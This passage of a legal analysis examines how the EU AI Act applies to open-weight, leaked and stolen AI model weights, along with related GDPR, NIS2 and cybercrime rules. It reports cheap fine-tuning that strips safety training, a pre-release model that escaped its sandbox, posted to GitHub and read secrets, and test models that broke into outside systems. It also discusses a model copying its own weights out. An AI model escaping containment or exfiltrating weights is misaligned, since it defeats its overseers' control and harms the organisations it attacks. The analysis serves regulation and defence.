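| Restrict supply | The provider blocks accounts in the EU. | The provider blocks EU downloads from its own page. Other copies stay online. |
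| Withdraw | The provider stops offering the model. | The provider deletes its upload. Anyone with a copy can upload it again. |
| Recall | The provider switches the model off. | The provider asks the users it knows of to delete their copies. |

Article 3 of the Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, both in the European Commission's text and in the amended version on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a court applied these definitions to models by analogy, a recall would be "any measure aiming to achieve" the model's return or an end to its use. A provider that deleted its upload, wrote to its known users and published a warning would then have a good case that it had complied, even if 50,000 copies remained in use.

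The licence limits how a provider can recall a model. Apache 2.0, a common open licence, grants irrevocable permission to copy and redistribute, so people who share the weights after the provider withdraws them are not breaching it. A provider that used a restrictive licence with a right to end it could at least tell users that their permission had ended. Such a provider has more paperwork under the Act, but also more ways to carry out a recall.

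Asking a provider to withdraw a published model can still be worthwhile, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company rather than buy the expensive hardware that the largest ones need. If the provider runs its own hosting service, it can shut that service down. Withdrawal also makes the model harder to find, and most businesses would hesitate to start using a withdrawn model. These measures would not stop a criminal who already has the weights. Other EU laws determine what repositories must do when someone reports a dangerous model.

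### Acting against the original provider

The original provider is the obvious target for enforcement because it placed the model on the market. If the model has systemic risk, the provider should have evaluated it before release. The Commission can fine the provider for failing to do so, regardless of what happens to copies of the weights.

The AI Office can evaluate an open-weight model without the provider's cooperation, whereas it needs the developer to grant access to a closed one. Its experts can download the published weights, fine-tune the model and measure what a hostile user could get out of it. They could therefore have evidence of a systemic risk before the provider replies to an inquiry.

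How much the provider has to fear depends on its business in Europe. A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million. The Commission can have a fine collected from assets in the member states, but not from a bank account in Hangzhou. Alibaba has European business to protect. According to Huxiu, Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products from design to disposal, as part of a wider partnership with Alibaba's cloud division. A small laboratory that uploads a model and sells nothing in Europe could probably ignore the Commission with little consequence.

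Such a laboratory may not have appointed a representative either. If its model has systemic risk, failing to appoint one is a separate breach that is easy to prove, but a fine for it would be just as hard to collect.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Those questions are harder to answer for an open-weight model. A provider that runs its own service can search its logs for signs of misuse, but a publisher of weights may learn of a serious incident from the news. The publisher must still track and report incidents, so it needs another way to hear about them, such as a contact address for companies that use the model.

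### Acting against people who modify the weights

Someone other than the developer may make a published model dangerous. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to remove most of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards it refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

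Under the European Commission's one-third rule, someone who modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP uses about 0.03% of the original training compute, and a thousandth of that threshold. On 100 Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation, the fine-tune would take a little over two days, while reaching the threshold would take more than six years.

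The Commission used a fraction because the compute needed for a given change grows with the size of the model, and it wanted to treat modifiers of large and small models alike. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the test. The rule works reasonably well for deciding who should document new training data, but it is a poor guide to danger because removing a safeguard takes far less training than teaching a model something new.

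Some modifiers will not know how much compute the original model took. If they cannot estimate it either, and the model has systemic risk, the guidelines set the modifier's threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. As a result, someone who uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model above is below the modifier's threshold if its developer has published the compute figure, but above it if nobody can estimate that figure.

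The one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could argue that a small fine-tune meets it by removing the safeguards. That argument has two difficulties. The European Commission's General FAQ states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, and a modifier who relied on that would be hard to call negligent. The Commission also disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, and on that logic removing them does not create a new risk.

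The guidelines suggest that the original provider should answer for small modifications. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how their changes will affect systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes. Cheap fine-tuning to remove safeguards is among the most predictable changes to a published model, so a provider that tested only the version it uploaded has probably not assessed the risk properly. This seems to be the Commission's best legal argument against the provider of a dangerous open model, and it does not depend on finding whoever did the fine-tuning.

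If a modifier passes the threshold and the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The modifier need only document the modification. These duties apply only if the modifier has also placed the modified model on the market, which a company that keeps it for its own use may not have done.

Merging is a harder case. Suppose someone combines the weights of two open models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission adds the two figures, so the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is presumed to have systemic risk. But merging takes almost no compute, and the guidelines do not explain how the one-third rule applies to it. If the rule applies literally, the person who merged the models is not the provider of the result, even though it is above the threshold, and the developers of the two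 originals did not make it.

### Companies that build the weights into products

A European company that builds published weights into a product is much easier to find, because it has an address, customers and a tax number. But it is usually the provider of an AI system, and the Act's duties for models stay with whoever published the weights. If Siemens adds a Qwen model to its software, Siemens has to comply with the rules for AI systems but does not have to evaluate Qwen.

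If a developer clearly excluded the EU, its duties pass to the company that uses the model there anyway. A developer that publishes weights under a licence barring Europeans might shift its duties this way, but it would lose the open-source exemption because the licence does not let everyone use the model. It would also have to explain why it left the files on a repository where anyone in Europe could download them.

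Under Article 93, the Commission can make requests only to model providers, so a recall of the model would not by itself oblige a company that built a product on the model to take that product off the market. A national authority could act against the product only if it showed that the product breached the rules for AI systems. A sensible company would replace the model anyway, since its customers would ask about the recall.

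Companies of this kind may be more useful to the AI Office as informants. Article 89 gives them the right to complain about the provider of a model they use, and according to Mätzler, the office has opened a reporting channel for them. A company that runs an open-weight model every day may well notice a fault that the provider, which has no access to users' logs, would miss.

### Models published before August 2025

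The Act's transition period also limits enforcement. Meta put Llama 3.1 405B on the European market before 2 August 2025, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's obligations for that model. By then, people will have been copying the weights for three years.

Under the single-model rule, a fine-tuned version that Meta published in 2026 from the same pre-training run would have the same deadline. Another company that modified Llama enough in 2026 to become a provider would have to meet the duties immediately, because it would be placing its own model on the market.

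Even in 2027, the Commission will not require providers of these older models to retrain them or make them unlearn anything where that cannot be done for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must explain any such case in the copyright policy and the training summary.

It is less clear whether the Commission could ask for a recall before August 2027. Article 93 does not expressly require a breach, so the Commission might argue that a serious risk is enough. But the Commission's AI Act Service Desk says the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models. That statement is broader than the transitional rule, which only gives providers time to comply, and a provider resisting a recall would cite it. The prohibitions, however, apply to AI systems of any age, so a company that builds a banned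 social-scoring tool on old weights has no grace period.

A provider probably could not avoid the duties by deleting its upload in July 2027. The duties fall on a provider that has placed the model on the market, and the Commission counts a model's use, as well as its availability, as part of its lifecycle. Other people would still be using the model after the deletion. But there would be little point in making the provider assess the risks of a three-year-old model that it no longer distributes and cannot change, and the AI Office would be wise to spend its time on newer releases.

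### Whether review should come before release

The time before publication matters much more for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can add a filter the same day, but once it has published the weights, it can only warn people.

Supporters of open release also have strong arguments, some of which legislators accepted. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, the Act's exemptions reflect open source's contribution to research, innovation and growth. Open weights are also cheaper to use. Huxiu reported that the company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that Floxy in Estonia saved about 92% with DeepSeek-V3.

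The argument for open weights that has gained the most ground in Europe is that they reduce dependence. When Anthropic's most advanced models went offline in June 2026 after the US government's order, its customers could do nothing. A company that has the weights on its own machines cannot be cut off this way. But for the same reason, the EU cannot recall a model that the US and China are unable to switch off.

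How much a review can achieve depends on whether any safeguard survives modification. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a determined attacker could train for longer. A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP on a 400-billion-parameter model would involve about four billion tokens, roughly 14 times as many as in that test. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and defending it.

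A review before release should test the model after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards, and compare the result with what people can already download. If an equally capable model has been public for six months, blocking another will protect hardly anyone, and European companies would lose a possible supplier. If the model would be the first that could guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid, a delay of a few months does little harm by comparison, since the developer can publish later.

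The Act does not require anyone's permission to publish weights, but it gives the AI Office a better chance to intervene when a developer sells access first. Suppose a company offers a new model to Europeans through an API in March and plans to publish the weights in June. The model is on the market from March, so the office can evaluate it in April. If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can ask the company to restrict supply, which would include not uploading the weights for Europeans to download. The company might instead offer to withhold the weights until it has tested a version without safeguards, and the Commission can make such a commitment binding under Article 93(3).

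The company could respond by publishing the weights everywhere except the EU, and copies would reach Europe within hours, but it would risk its API business in the EU. A developer that publishes the weights without first selling access gives the office no such opportunity. The office may then have only the early notice that the model was in training and whatever the developer is willing to share.

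## Finding who is responsible for stolen or leaked weights

Outsiders can also obtain weights without the developer's permission. A stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one, but it is not obvious that a developer whose weights were stolen has placed a model on the market.

### Leaks and thefts so far

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March someone posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta continued to approve researchers and sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but people kept sharing the files directly with one another.

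In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The copy carried a watermark. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but did not demand that the copy be removed.

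Both leaks happened before the Act entered into force. Even now, the Act would not require Meta to protect LLaMA against theft, because the security duty covers only models with systemic risk. Training the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 5% of the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The clearest recent theft involved Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered intruders using its internal credentials, and at first it found no sign that they had reached customers' models. A month later it said they had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reported that the incomplete models included weights. In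 a second breach, on 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks replaced credentials, isolated the affected systems, and brought in law enforcement and the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Outsiders can also exploit a model without copying its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a group of users got into the restricted model in April 2026 by guessing its location. In September, US agencies warned that six China-based companies had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). Distillation means training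 a new model on another model's answers, so a company that distils a rival's model and sells the result in the EU becomes the new model's provider, though a thief who sells the original weights may not count as a provider.

### Whether a leak places a model on the market

Article 3 does not mention theft or consent, so responsibility for stolen or leaked weights depends on its usual tests of supply, commercial activity and who counts as the provider.

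Under the Blue Guide, supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons for the transfer of ownership, possession or another right after the stage of manufacture, according to the text in EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026). A thief takes the weights without any offer or agreement from the developer, so the developer has not supplied them. The thief may well supply other people by uploading the weights publicly, since that offers the file to anyone who wants it. If the stolen model was unfinished, as at Fireworks, it is also doubtful that the stage of manufacture was over.

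The Guide does not settle who places stolen goods on the market when the thief sells them. Under the Guide, only manufacturers and importers can place goods on the market, and someone who sells kettles stolen from a warehouse in Lille is neither. This gap matters little for kettles, because the factory built the stolen ones to the same standard as the rest and the police can seize them. But stolen weights may come from a model that nobody has finished testing, and buyers can copy them. The Guide also has limited authority here. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) notes that it is not legally binding and applies mainly to CE-marked goods such as machinery and toys.

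The Court of Justice's product liability ruling in *Veedfald* (2001) gives a better indication of what it might decide. A defective fluid had ruined a donor kidney, and the Court considered the defence that a producer never put its product into circulation. It said the defence mainly covers cases in which someone else caused the product to leave the process of manufacture. The AI Act uses different words for a different purpose, but the Court would probably also decline to treat the theft of a model as the company placing it on the market.

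A thief who sells copies of a model, or access to a copy, is acting commercially, while one who uploads it once for free to get attention probably is not. British government guidance, *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety*, treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as in principle not commercial. A group that posts stolen models every month to advertise its hacking services would have a weaker claim to be a hobbyist.

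The bigger obstacle is that Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who has developed the model or had it developed. A thief who renames a stolen model and sells it markets it under their own name but has done neither. An example in the Commission's guidelines treats whoever uploads a model to a public repository as its provider, which read literally would include a leaker. The example makes sense for developers and people they authorise, but applying it to a thief would contradict Article 3(3), which the guidelines cannot override.

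An unauthorised release is therefore probably not market placement by the developer, and it probably does not make the leaker a provider either. Recital 115 supports this reading because it lists unauthorised releases among the dangers that cybersecurity should address. The opposing argument is that the Act aims to protect Europeans, who can use the model either way. That aim justifies enforcing the security duty strictly, but it is a poor reason to make a developer whose weights were stolen publish a summary of its training data.

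### Four ways for weights to get out

| What happened | Who is the provider? | Which duty may have failed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone leaks a model already on sale in the EU through an API | The developer | Security, if the model has systemic risk |
| Someone steals a model that its developer never released | Probably nobody, unless internal use or a shared pre-training run had already put the model on the market | None, with the same exception |
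| An employee or partner uploads the weights | The developer, if the uploader had authority to publish or an EU partner already had the model | Release duties if the upload was authorised, otherwise security |
| A model copies itself out | The developer, if the model was already on the market | Security and risk assessment, if the model has systemic risk |

The API case is the simplest, because the developer was the provider before the leak and remains so. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must report a leak that counts as a serious incident, and the Code sets a deadline of days. The developer must also revise its risk assessment. An assessment that relied on filters running on the company's own servers is out of date once other people can run the model without them. The developer does not gain the open-source exemption, because it never granted anyone a licence.

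A thief who steals an unreleased model and uses it in secret supplies it to nobody. The Fireworks case also involves a hosting company, which only ran the machines. If a customer was fine-tuning an open-weight model there, the customer almost certainly used too little compute to become a model provider under the one-third rule, so the Act probably gave nobody a duty to protect those incomplete models. If a Fireworks customer had been the provider of a model with systemic risk, Article 55 would have required the customer to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Renting that infrastructure would not have transferred the duty to Fireworks.

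Whether an employee's upload counts as the company's own depends mainly on what the employee had authority to do. In competition law, the Court of Justice attributes to a company the acts of people authorised to act for it, even if its managers did not know of them, as in *Musique Diffusion française* (1983). By analogy, a release engineer who mistakenly publishes the weights before the planned date has published them for the company. The model reaches the market that day, and the company should have finished its documentation and risk assessment by then. This risk is realistic, since a sample prompt in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions that details of the open-weight model had leaked in the previous couple of days. An employee who copies the weights onto a private drive and uploads them against instructions is closer to a thief than to someone acting for the company.

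Partners usually have the weights because the developer supplied them. If miqu leaked today and the early customer were in the EU, Mistral would have placed the model on the market when it delivered the weights to that customer, even if few others had them. The customer or its employee would breach a contract by uploading the weights, but neither would become a provider. If the developer watermarks each partner's copy differently, it can tell from the leaked file whose copy it was and whether the leak began inside its own company.

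No developer has reported a model copying its own weights out, but some of the necessary steps have happened. In July 2026 OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. If a model used such credentials to copy its weights to a rented server in Frankfurt, nobody would have supplied the model, because supply under the Blue Guide requires at least two legal or natural persons and a model is neither. The developer would be responsible only if the Act already covered the model. In that case, the Commission could ask why the security failed and whether the developer had assessed the risk of losing control.

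### People who host, fine-tune or build on the copy

Leaked weights may pass between many people, most of whom have no duties under the Act's rules for models.

A repository that stores the leaked weights is not the model's provider. A company that rents out access to the model supplies it commercially but did not develop it, so the company can argue, as the thief can, that it is not the provider either. If the company offers a finished chatbot, however, it has developed an AI system and is that system's provider. It must then tell people they are talking to a machine, which is a very light duty for a company selling access to a stolen frontier model.

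Someone who fine-tunes the copy becomes a provider only if the change is large enough under the one-third rule and the modified model then reaches the market. If the stolen model had systemic risk, a modifier who became a provider would have to notify the Commission and protect the stolen weights against theft.

A European company that builds a product on a copy of stolen or leaked weights is the provider of an AI system. If the system is high-risk, the company will have to prepare technical documentation once those rules apply, and the model's developer is unlikely to help. A software company in Lyon, for example, would struggle to show how its recruitment tool works if it knew only the name of the user who uploaded the model. The Act would not prevent a company from using the copy in an ordinary writing assistant, but trade-secret law might. Computer-crime law might also apply to whoever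 broke in to take the weights.

The Commission could try to go further and apply its rule for models whose developers have clearly excluded the EU. That rule passes the duties to the company that builds on the model. A developer that kept its weights secret has excluded everyone, so the company in Lyon would have to meet the model duties itself. This would at least give the AI Office someone to contact. But the guidelines describe an explicit exclusion, usually in a licence, and a secret model has no licence. The rule is open to challenge even in its original form.

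The company in Lyon may not know the model's origin. When miqu appeared, users could only guess from its answers that it came from Mistral. It would be hard to call a company negligent for using a model that came with a false name and a plausible licence, but the company could not claim ignorance if it kept using the model after the developer had publicly identified the copy.

### The duty to keep weights secure

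Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but does not define it. Under Recital 115, providers should consider accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. They could secure the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets with measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks, such as security policies and physical access controls.

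A theft of weights does not by itself prove that the developer breached its security duty. The Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule this way in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers published personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the break-in alone did not show that the agency's protection was inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove it was appropriate. A fine under the AI Act requires intent or negligence, so a developer that left its weights in a storage folder open to all 3,000 employees would risk a fine, while one that lost them through an unknown flaw in its processors probably would not.

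The Code of Practice gives the AI Office firmer commitments to check. In Commitment 6, signatories promise enough security to keep the risks from unauthorised release or access and from theft acceptable. Under Measure 6.1, they set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The goal must also cover any other attackers the company expects, and a frontier developer could hardly claim that it did not expect foreign intelligence services.

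The Code's more detailed measures include a register of every place where the weights are stored, encryption, background checks on people who could gain access, and isolation to stop a model from copying itself out. Limits on outgoing data can also help, because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but nine days if outgoing data were capped at ten megabits per second, which would give staff time to notice.

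It is unclear how well such measures work against a capable attacker. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, about a RAND report on protecting weights, Nevo discussed routes ranging from human insiders to attacks on suppliers, and why current best practice may not be enough. The second Fireworks breach came through a supplier.

Under the Code, a developer's commitment to secure a model's weights lasts until they are publicly available for download or securely deleted. Any model less capable than one whose weights are publicly available is exempt. The drafters presumably had deliberate publication in mind, but read literally, these terms also cover leaks. If a thief posted a frontier model online, the developer's security commitment for that model would end, and every weaker model in the industry would become exempt. Guarding the original achieves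 little if millions have downloaded the leaked copy, but if few people have found it, the developer may still be able to limit its spread. The AI Office should therefore reject the literal reading where it can.

### The models most worth stealing

Article 55(1)(d) binds only providers of models covered by the Act, and a thief may prefer a model that is not covered. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that an attacker could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because even a state such as Russia lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. The exception is an unreleased model that offers better performance for its price than anything on sale. A spy agency has other reasons to steal, but it also prefers unreleased models because it can already buy access to released ones. Unreleased models may also lack the safeguards that companies add for customers.

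The Act's coverage of these models is disputed. Mythos Preview was probably not on the EU market in April 2026, when outsiders reportedly gained access to it. If so, Anthropic may have had no duty under the Act to keep them out, unless the model shared a pre-training run with one already on sale there. The European Commission's view of internal use would extend the security duty to more unreleased models. So would an example in the Blue Guide which, according to Cooley, suggests that a manufacturer places products on the market when it supplies them to its own employees. But Cooley notes that this example appears to conflict with the Guide's rule on products made for own use.

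Responsibility is even harder to establish when the weights are stolen before launch. Suppose thieves copy a model with systemic risk on 20 June and the developer launches it in the EU on 1 July. If the security duty starts at launch, the developer did not breach it on 20 June. Recital 115 supports an earlier start, since it calls for protection along the entire lifecycle "if appropriate", and protection that starts after the theft is too late. But "if appropriate" leaves room for exceptions, and a recital cannot create a duty. If the developer cancels the launch because of the theft, it has an even stronger case that it never had a duty, although the stolen copy is just as dangerous.

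The AI Office has one practical way around this. Companies often keep released and unreleased weights on the same clusters, behind the same logins. A provider that sells in the EU a model with systemic risk must protect that model's infrastructure, so the office can ask who has access to the cluster, how the company limits outgoing data and whether an intruder could have reached the model's weights. The answers will also reveal much about the security of everything else stored there. A company could keep its unreleased models out of these inquiries by moving them to separate machines, and a laboratory that sells nothing in the EU would not face the questions.

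## Using other EU laws where the AI Act does not apply

A laboratory with no duties under the AI Act may still have duties under other EU laws. If it trains a model on personal data, data-protection law can apply from the day it starts collecting that data. If the model breaks into someone's computers, a criminal or civil case may follow. These laws apply mostly because a company handles personal data, runs an important network, sells software or causes damage, not because of what its model can do.

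### Training on personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation processes personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, even if the organisation never sells or releases anything. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers the whole development phase of a model, including data collection and training. Text from the web almost always contains personal details, so the GDPR can apply to the training of most large language models, including those that a developer later shelves or keeps for its own staff.

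However, Article 3 of the GDPR limits its territorial reach. An organisation with an office in the EU must comply when it processes data in the context of that office's activities, wherever its computers are. An organisation without one must comply only if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there. A US laboratory that trains the successor to a chatbot it sells in Spain probably meets the first condition. A laboratory that sells nothing in Europe and trains on old forum posts by Spaniards can argue that it meets neither.

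Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis, which does not require people's consent. The EDPB describes a three-step test. First, the developer must have a lawful, clearly defined and real interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users. Second, it must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. Third, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's, which depends partly on whether they could have expected this use of their data. Not scraping websites that object to it helps a developer pass the third step.

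Data-protection authorities can order an organisation to hand over information about its data processing without first showing that a model is on the market, so they can ask about models that the AI Office may never hear of. The European Data Protection Board expects developers to describe the type of model and its expected functions even at an early stage, and this may include whether the model is for internal use.

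Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A data-protection authority can also order a developer to delete unlawfully processed data. If that is impossible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The AI Office has no comparable power over an unreleased model. But the authority must first find a data-protection breach, and a model's hacking ability does not count as one.

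### When the weights are personal data

People can sometimes extract personal details from a trained model, even though it does not store its training data as a list of records. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could obtain training subjects' personal data, either by extracting it directly from the model or through queries. According to DLA Piper (2026), the French authority, CNIL, also locates the risk in the model rather than in the system around it. A filter that stops a chatbot from revealing home addresses offers no protection once other people have the weights and can run the model without the filter.

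The same weights can therefore be anonymous in one setting and not in another. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can attack. A developer that plans to publish an internal model should repeat the anonymity assessment first.

The assessment should also cover theft, because the EDPB includes unintended disclosure in it. If stolen weights contain personal data, the theft is a personal data breach, and the developer must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it. This duty does not depend on training compute, so it could apply to a leaked model far below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

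A business that runs published or leaked weights containing personal data is responsible for its own processing. The EDPB expects it to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully, for instance by looking at the source of the data and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not remove other people's copies, but authorities could act against each European business that used one.

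Some of these rules may change. In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed on their position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a basis for AI development. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the governments would let sensitive data, such as health details, remain in training data only if it was there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. A company that publishes its model's weights could hardly promise that, since it gives the whole model to third parties.

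The governments also want companies to report only high-risk breaches, within 96 hours instead of 72. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and rejected a narrower one from the Commission. None of this is law yet, and KIberblick expects Parliament's position in February 2027.

### Which data-protection authority can act

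In November 2024 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. The allegations included failing to report a March 2023 data breach, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

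The court relied on the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the alleged breaches happened. Its Irish establishment was recognised in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that the Irish authority had become the lead authority.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, argues that this reasoning may leave no authority able to act, because it is doubtful that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. It gives the example of DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened an EU establishment a month before a fine, every pending case could fail.

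The criticism is persuasive. The one-stop-shop is meant to spare a company from answering to many authorities at once, not to exempt it from oversight. Courts in other countries do not have to follow the Court of Rome, and the Court of Justice may still settle the question. Until then, an authority investigating a developer with no EU office should decide quickly and separate breaches that have ended from those that continue.

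### Security duties for networks and products

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires organisations in listed sectors to manage risks to their networks and report significant incidents. It generally covers medium-sized and large organisations, including hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. Member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" entities, and no less than €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones.

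The directive does not list AI development as a sector. A developer may still be covered if it also runs a cloud service or counts as a research organisation, which the directive defines as an entity whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. That definition could fit a young laboratory in Paris better than a company that earns its revenue mainly from chatbot subscriptions.

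If NIS2 applies to an organisation, it covers the networks the organisation uses for its own operations, even if it has no model on the market. A covered laboratory must therefore secure a cluster that holds only unreleased weights, which the AI Act may not require. But NIS2 is of little use when a model escapes and attacks someone else. The reporting duty covers incidents that significantly affect an organisation's own services, so a covered victim must report the break-in, but the laboratory may not have to.

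Differences between national laws complicate the use of NIS2. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many, including France, missed the deadline. In December 2026, Pliauškaitė reported in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that requirements still varied between countries and that the Commission was seeking comments on common templates for incident reports.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products that connect to a device or network, once someone supplies them on the EU market. This includes a downloadable coding agent but not a model that its developer never releases. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software by itself, because the law defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses. The law does not cover free open-source software unless it is supplied commercially.

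In December 2026 only a small part of the Cyber Resilience Act applied to manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents affecting their products, with an early warning within 24 hours. The main duties, such as assessing a product's cybersecurity risks and providing security updates, start on 11 December 2027. Pliauškaitė reported that European standards bodies published the first supporting standards on 18 November. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

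Even in 2028 the law will help little with dangerous models. It requires manufacturers to make their products hard to attack, but this does not stop the products from attacking others.

### Break-ins without intent

*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to make attacks on computer systems a crime. It covers gaining access by defeating a security measure, seriously disrupting a system, damaging data and intercepting private transmissions. Each act must be intentional and "without right", meaning the system's owner or another right holder has not authorised it, or national law does not permit it.

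This matches, in every respect except intent, what happened in the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' systems. A model cannot be a defendant, and although its developers intended it to hack something, they believed the target was part of an exercise. Recital 17 excludes liability where a person acts without criminal intent, for instance because they did not know that access was unauthorised.

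Prosecutors have two difficult ways around this. First, in some countries a person acts intentionally if they foresee a result as likely and accept it. An engineer who watched a model escape twice and then ran the same test again without fixing the environment might meet that standard, but carelessness alone would not. Second, prosecutors could look at what staff did after discovering the break-in. French law punishes remaining in a system as well as entering it, so staff who realised the target was real and let the model continue would be in a much worse legal position than staff who stopped it.

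A company can also be liable, but only if a person committed an offence. Under Article 10, either someone in a leading position must have committed the offence for the company's benefit, or poor supervision by such a person must have allowed someone under the company's authority to commit it. An AI agent does not count as a person under the company's authority, so even very poor supervision of an agent does not make the company liable under the article if no human committed an offence.

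The directive applies more clearly to people who steal weights or use a model to attack others. Article 7 also covers making or distributing hacking tools, but only if the program is designed or adapted primarily for the listed offences and the person intends it to be used for one of them. It could cover someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to break into banks and sells it to criminals, but it would not cover the developer who published the original model for general use.

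The maximum prison sentence must be at least two years in ordinary cases. It must be at least five years if someone disrupts a system or damages data and this causes serious damage or affects critical infrastructure. Reading files alone does not trigger the five-year requirement, even in a power station. Companies face fines and possibly the closure of establishments used for the offence.

### Compensation after damage

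The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to victims of defective products, even without intent or negligence. It expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals describe the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

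A claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These powers matter for AI because a claimant cannot examine a model's weights to find out why it gave a fatal dose.

The directive has three limits that are important here:

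- Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data that people use only professionally do not count, so a company cannot recover the cost of rebuilding its servers.
- A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service means first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, so a model that a company's Dublin staff use for work might qualify, but one that never leaves a laboratory in California would not.
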